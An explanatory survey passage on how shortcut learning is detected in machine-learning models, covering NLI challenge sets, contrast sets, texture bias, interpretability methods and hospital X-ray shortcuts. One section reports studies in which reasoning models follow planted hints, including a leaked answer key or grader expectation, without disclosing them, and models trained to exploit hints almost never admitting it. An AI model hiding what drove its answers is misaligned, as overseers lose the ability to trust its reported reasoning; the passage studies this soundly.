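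People find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, whereas an earlier study found human accuracy of 92% on MultiNLI. But the crowd workers were about as accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) as when it was not (77%), so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97% on HANS.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT and ESIM scored 99% to 100% in every category. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the overlap examples where the shortcut fails, as expected of a model that does not use word order.

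BERT might have reached a perfect score by memorising the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still scored 100% on swaps of subject and object, up from 0%. Other results suggest that it had learned new shortcuts. "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails that the banker ran, and BERT originally got 100% of such examples right. In one run, the researchers left these examples out of training, along with similar ones that use words such as "unless", where the opening clause is not entailed. BERT then got only 3% of the entailed examples right but 100% of the others, so it was treating nearly every opening clause as not entailed.

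Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used a smaller intervention to test whether BERT lacked the necessary grammar or had it but did not apply it to NLI. They swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MultiNLI, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became a sentence in which the El Grecos contain the collection. They labelled each pair of original and swapped sentences "neutral" and added at most 1,215 of these pairs to the training data, less than half a percent of the total.

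Adding sentence pairs to BERT's training data raised its average accuracy on overlap examples where the shortcut fails from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. BERT also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. For example, its accuracy at recognising that "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't entail that the doctors saw the manager rose from 41% to 89%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help.

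This is better evidence against the unfamiliarity objection than the retraining on HANS templates. The added sentences came from MultiNLI, so the HANS sentences were about as unfamiliar as before, but BERT did much better on them. It had apparently already learned the relevant grammar, though its original training rarely required it. Accuracy on passives, however, reached only 13%, and Min and colleagues suggest that pre-training may not have taught BERT enough about them.

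A more general method is to fine-tune a model briefly on a few challenge examples and then test it on both the challenge set and the original test set. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) distinguishes three outcomes:

- If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If it still fails on the challenge set, the model itself has a weakness that some exposure does not fix.
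- If it gets worse on the original test set, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different artefacts or a different mix of labels.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) studied the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a table. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited examples improved its accuracy on similar edits but lowered it on the original tests.

The first outcome doesn't show that the model had been using a shortcut, because a few examples could also help a model whose only problem was an unfamiliar format. It also doesn't show that the model has now learned the intended task. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) describes an earlier suspicion that such fine-tuning had fitted a model to the challenge set's own artefacts. BERT's new mistake about opening clauses shows how this can happen.

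### Random seeds

A model's score on a challenge set can depend heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier on top.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary MultiNLI test, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of its examples. On the HANS overlap examples where the shortcut fails, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. It ranged from 0% to 66% on swaps of subject and object, and from 4% to 76% on sentences with prepositional phrases, such as the one about the judge behind the manager. No model got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

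This is a clear case of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. It also means that comparing two training methods on HANS requires many runs of each. The 16% that BERT scored in the original HANS study is well within the range that chance alone can produce.

### Arguments with the claim reversed

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, removed a cue by mirroring the test set. Each example has a claim, a reason and two assumptions, called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

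BERT's best run scored 77%, about three points below the average for untrained people. When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone, which should make the task impossible, its best run still scored 71%.

One of the cues was the word "not". It appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of examples (its coverage, $\xi$), and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time (its productivity, $\pi$). A rule that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses when the word doesn't distinguish them would have an accuracy of

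$$\xi\pi + \tfrac12(1-\xi) = 0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.5 \times 0.36 \approx 57\%.$$

On the test set alone, the same rule would score only about 52%, so BERT must have combined this cue with others.

To remove all cues in the warrants, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test example with the claim negated. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right and wrong warrants swap. Every pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule that looks only at the warrants, or only at the warrants and the reason, scores exactly 50%. BERT, still trained on the original data without negated copies, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%.

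Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the fall, because most of the negated claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension, and the mirrored test supports this. Their other argument is weaker because it sums gains between the best runs from separate sets of 20. BERT's best score was 71% with warrants alone, and it rose by four points when BERT also saw the reason and by two when it saw the claim instead, which together make up the full 77%. But the median fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added.

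### Small edits that change the answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a dataset also edit some of its test examples by hand. Each edit should be small, which leaves most of the artefacts in place, and should usually change the correct answer. The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The editors do not see a model's outputs, so that they don't target one model's quirks.

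Researchers did this for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. Scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. For four datasets, the researchers answered a sample of the questions themselves, but nobody answered questions they had edited. The table gives scores out of 100.

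| Dataset | Model: original / edited | Model's consistency | People: original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 / 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 90.3 / 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
| Quoref (whom or what does a text refer to?) | 70.5 / 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 / 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a described effect to a new situation) | 47.7 / 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 / 73.0 |

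The human scores help show whether the edited examples were simply harder. On IMDb, people did almost equally well on both versions, so the difficulty of the edits is unlikely to explain the model's drop of 9.6 points. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions may explain much of its drop.

The clearest sign of a fixed response came from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". Changing the sentence to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes the phrase belong to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the original phrases and 46.0% on the edited ones. It got both versions right only 17.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 30% expected if its errors on the two were independent. Its answers seem to have depended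 mainly on the words before the phrase, which the edit didn't change.

### Shape against texture

With photographs, researchers can put cues for two different objects into one picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They had first tested networks on silhouettes and outlines. Convolutional networks did much worse than people on these, but this may have been because the networks had trained on photographs and the drawings were too unfamiliar. Combining cues keeps both in the picture and keeps the image statistics closer to those of a photograph.

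They produced 1,280 such pictures with style transfer, which applies the texture of one image to the contents of another. They used only source images that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a network could not have missed the shape because it failed to recognise the original object. Human participants were told that there was no right answer and picked one of 16 categories.

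When people chose one of the two cued categories, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

One reason for the preference may be that texture is enough to classify pictures in ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which the networks had trained. A modified ResNet-50 that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right category in its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch-based network scored only 10.0% on this version. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on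 the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

The retrained network also coped better with almost every image distortion tested, except blurring. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs (82.6% top-five accuracy, against 92.9%), but training on both versions and then fine-tuning on ImageNet closed this gap. The four networks that preferred texture date from 2012 to 2015, so their percentages are not reliable estimates for current image models. ResNet-50's change from 22% to 81% shows that the preference can depend heavily on the training data, even with the same architecture.

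### Automating the search

Designing these tests by hand requires someone to suspect a cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search and the test for text classifiers. On MultiNLI, the procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
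2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label, provided that the link also holds in a part of the data set aside for checking. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
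4. A screening test checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when a pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without being told what it should be.

If $x$ is an original example, $x'$ its edited version and $y$ the label that the pattern predicts, the effect of the edit is

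$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met both criteria for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa. The table lists five of these patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

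| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall (BERT) | Shortcut in BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than half their words | entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 points | yes / yes |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | yes / yes |
| The hypothesis has a negation word | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | yes / yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | yes / no |
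| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | no / no |

The procedure rediscovered word overlap and negation, although GPT-4o's instructions had mentioned word overlap as an example of something the code could check. In principle, a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence of this, but it is a poor example because the pattern's average fall was larger than that of the pattern above it, and the test used only 27 edited examples, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

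They also ran the test on two sets of film reviews, where the patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns they could test passed. They expected this because such words express the sentiment that the model should detect. An edit that removes these words but keeps a review positive has to express the praise in some other way, so the result shows that the classifier doesn't need those particular words, not that it ignores them.

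The patterns can also guide retraining. The best of several methods raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On a dataset of toxic online comments, retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

Edits meant to remove a pattern can change other things too. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. But reducing word overlap means rewriting much of a sentence, and when an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. On the toxic comments, they also removed one pattern at a time, and nine of ten patterns still passed for BERT. Making equally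 large edits that leave the pattern in place would be another useful control.

An edit can also change too little. In one accepted example, about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code's list of negation words did not include "cannot", so it no longer detected one, but the hypothesis was still negative. Edits like this could make a model seem less dependent on negation than it is.

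Automation widens the range of cues that can be suspected, but a cue must still be suspected before it can be tested. UNMASK finds only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. Contrast sets don't require anyone to identify the shortcut, because a small edit to an example leaves unknown artefacts in place along with known ones. But they cover only a few variations of each example, and Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can show that a model has failed to learn the task, not that it has succeeded.

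## Can a shortcut be found by looking inside the model?

Researchers can look for shortcuts by studying how a model reaches its answers instead of editing its inputs. They examine which parts of the input influenced the answer, what the internal activations represent, how confident the model was, or what reasons it wrote down.

### Mapping what mattered

An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score for its contribution to the model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to compute such a map, starts from the model's score for a class and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

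$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

For example, if a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the units that sent them get relevance 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this method to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of local image patterns. Both recognised horses accurately. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

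The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" response but hardly affected the network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated it with a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis:

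1. Compute a map for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links maps by their similarity and looks for sets with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues from the clustering. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated.
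5. Have a person examine the few resulting groups and judge whether each reflects a sensible strategy.

For horses, this produced four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding scenery. It also exposed a shortcut that people had missed when checking the maps by hand. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the mostly plain blue padding that made their pictures square, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

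The aeroplane case shows that attribution maps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut. But the tag and the padding were both in separate parts of the picture from the object. A shortcut based on an animal's texture would be harder to spot, because the map would highlight the animal whether or not the model relied on texture.

### Do explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models with known shortcuts. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. The models judged age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

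To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the planted class. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

One study compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps from a model that used the tag as a shortcut scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Maps from a normal model, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the four mapping methods reliably revealed it.

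Someone who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two models' maps on such X-rays and concluded that the maps would not alert a user. But three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. A user would still need a shortcut-free model to see the difference, and even then it would not point to the tag.

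They also tested two other explanation methods. In concept activation, the user supplies pictures that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method estimates how sensitive a class score is to that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but scores for other concepts did not reveal them. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced a particular prediction. It can reveal a tag if the user chooses a test picture with a tag and notices that the top-ranked pictures have one too.

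Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
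| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, explanations raised some doubt, lowering the model's median rating from 4 to 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) replaces inspection by eye with a statistical test. The test ranks image regions by their importance to the model, then compares the ranking with that of a second model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. Similar rankings suggest a shortcut. Users still have to choose the attribute, but they don't have to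 mark where the cue is.

### Present in the model or used by it?

Researchers can also look for a feature in a model's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from these activations. If a probe can predict a person's gender from the activations of a model that classifies occupations, the activations contain information about gender. The model's output may still not depend on that information, just as a linear model can include a feature whose weight is zero.

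A probe for one concept can succeed by detecting another that is correlated with it. If most nurses in the data are women, a probe for gender can do well by detecting occupation. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that test one concept at a time for flagging concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other.

A stronger test is to remove the feature from the activations and see whether the output changes. If $m(x)$ is some measure of the output for input $x$, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of setting an activation $a$ to zero is

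$$m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a=0)) - m(x).$$

The "do" means the researcher changes $a$ directly and leaves the input unchanged. A large effect shows that the output depended on $a$. A small effect is harder to interpret because other activations may carry the same information.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied this test to occupation and gender. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every label. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

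Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. People can interpret these features more easily than neurons. The researchers estimated the effect of removing each feature and found 67 that mattered to the classifier. They read texts that strongly activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to occupation, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier on the original biased biographies.

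| Classifier | Correct occupation | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignores gender, its answers should match gender about 50% of the time. Removing the features lowered the match from 87.4% to 54.0%, which is direct evidence that the original classifier used those features. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced test data to choose which ones to remove.

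The method does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but Marks and colleagues had planted this one themselves, so they knew what an irrelevant feature might look like. A blinded test, like the one by Adebayo and colleagues, would show whether people who did not know the shortcut could make the same judgements. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, which could include a shortcut. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three language models with a faster way of choosing features. The classifiers' answers again matched gender close to 50% of the time, with similar accuracy on occupation.

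### When features are mixed together

Removal is less informative when the same part of a network handles both the shortcut and the intended feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied this with photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the pictures of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones, so a patch could serve as a shortcut to "benign". They gave each neuron a score for how much it focused on the patch:

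$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|B_{ij} \cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|},$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the region of picture $j$ that matters most to neuron $i$, and $M_j$ is the region that people have marked as the patch. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Computing it requires knowing the shortcut and where it appears.

ResNet-18, a convolutional network, did worst on malignant lesions with a patch added, where its accuracy was 37%. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised this only to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, yet the average neuron score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The network still represented the patch but relied on it much less, so a search for patch neurons would have missed most of the improvement.

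The score could also miss a severe shortcut. A vision transformer, which lets every part of a picture influence every other part, had a worst-group accuracy of only 16%. Its average neuron score was 0.23, lower than ResNet-18's, because its neurons responded to more widely spread regions.

In another experiment, Le and colleagues removed connections that the network used for benign lesions with patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to about 49%, so those connections also carried information about malignancy. A drop in accuracy after removing part of a network therefore doesn't show that the part represented only the shortcut.

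Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, looked for signs of unreliable answers across a model's layers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing only the one word that gave the patient's gender altered between 9.7% of answers (for gout) and 53.5% (for hypertension). They then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see whether each layer favoured "yes" or "no".

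These readings often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Right and wrong answers looked nearly identical both when the preference grew steadily and when early and late layers disagreed. Wrong answers stood out only when an early preference stopped growing.

The readings still helped to locate some answers that depended on gender. Sakib and colleagues used them to decide which answers to adjust, and in which direction. This corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word was changed, but only 4.9% of those that persisted after the change. To check whether the first kind was easier to correct, they pushed every wrong answer equally towards the right one. That corrected 13.7% of the first kind and 14.8% of the second, so ease of correction doesn't explain the difference. The researchers knew that gender was the cue from swapping the word, not from the layer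 readings.

### Confidence as a warning

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether low confidence or other signals could expose false answers that a model bases on a shortcut instead of knowledge. They invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on some of these people and asked about others.

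The detectors used the model's probabilities for its own words, its attention patterns, or a probe trained on its activations. Some worked well when $\rho$ was zero, but most failed when it reached 0.9. Teaching the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as $\rho$ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

A simplified mathematical model helps explain the result. Suppose that labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and that in one region of the input space the label is $+1$ with probability 0.99. The average label there is

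$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98.$$

A model that has learned this pattern gives a score near 0.98 to every new input in the region, including one whose true label is $-1$. A detector that flags only scores below a lower threshold will miss that error. Wang and colleagues proved versions of this result for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to training examples and approximates very wide neural networks. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but could not generalise.

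They also asked GPT-5 and three other language models factual questions. They had no direct measure of spurious correlation, so they counted how often the people, places and things in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When the overlap was greater, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts. For the two models whose internal states they could inspect, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because names may also appear together for good reasons.

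### Does written reasoning disclose the cue?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could help expose shortcuts if it reliably mentioned the cues that influence the models, but it can be misleading, as when models describe images they never received. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

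Across 10,276 such cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the hint but had little relation to model size.

| What the hint claimed | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
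| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Under a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%. Models may often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. The wording of the hints also matters. Chen and colleagues earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using more explicit hints and a different judging method.

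A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

Training may make a model more likely to disclose that it followed a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a reward meant to make a model's answer depend more closely on its written reasoning. In its examples, a model trained with this reward mentions the hint, while one trained with an earlier reward follows the hint without mentioning it. Both models still switch from the right answer to the wrong one, so disclosure helps a reader notice the problem but doesn't prevent it.

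All these hints are statements in the prompt, which a model can easily quote. A shortcut learned in training, such as a preference for certain words, may be much harder for it to report. Young cites a result from Chen and colleagues that is closer to this case. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

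## How are shortcuts found in medical AI?

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and the way they mark and store images, so medical datasets can contain shortcuts that nobody added on purpose. A text-only model succeeded on a chest X-ray benchmark by using cues in the questions, but the images contain cues too. The image cues are hard to study because a model may do worse at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

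### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives each network's AUC on new X-rays. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

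| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The first two networks each did worse at the other's hospital than at their own. They also scored lower in Indiana, but those drops could have been due to chance. The third network did much better on the pooled test, which mixed the two hospitals, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. This suggests that it was using the hospital itself as a cue.

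The hospital was a useful cue because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and treats two X-rays from the same hospital as a tie, which counts as half. Its AUC is the average of those two shares:

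$$\frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the lungs completely.

A network can follow the rule only if it can recognise the hospital. One trained to do that correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH X-ray (36 out of 49, on average) were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

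To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the shortcut, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied the rate at each hospital from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
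| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A larger difference in disease rates between the hospitals raised the pooled score and lowered the Indiana score. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the first comparison, because the sets were designed to differ only in those rates. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, since only 39 of the X-rays there had a pneumonia label.

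### What a drop at another hospital can mean

A model can do worse at a new hospital because the patients are different. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not fully separate these effects from shortcuts.

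The size of a drop can also be misleading. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop of the three, from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but it still had the highest score there. Much of the drop came from its inflated score on the pooled data from the two hospitals.

A model that scores consistently across hospitals may still rely on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays with that label show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it would miss the patients who most need the diagnosis because they have not yet been treated.

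### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, gathered from published figures and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. They also built a second dataset whose positive and negative X-rays both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but still from separate collections.

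DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two X-ray datasets and tested them on both. The average AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out X-rays from the networks' own datasets, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Drawing all the X-rays from one region did not prevent the drop.

The researchers then tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's complexity was not responsible. The two datasets might also have defined a positive case differently. Published figures tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

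Attribution maps highlighted the markers for left and right, so the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, four produced a larger rise. For the positive X-ray, the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must also have been using other features.

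Some of those features may be shortcuts that survive external validation. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in images from hospitals not used in training. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, it can raise the networks' scores on both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

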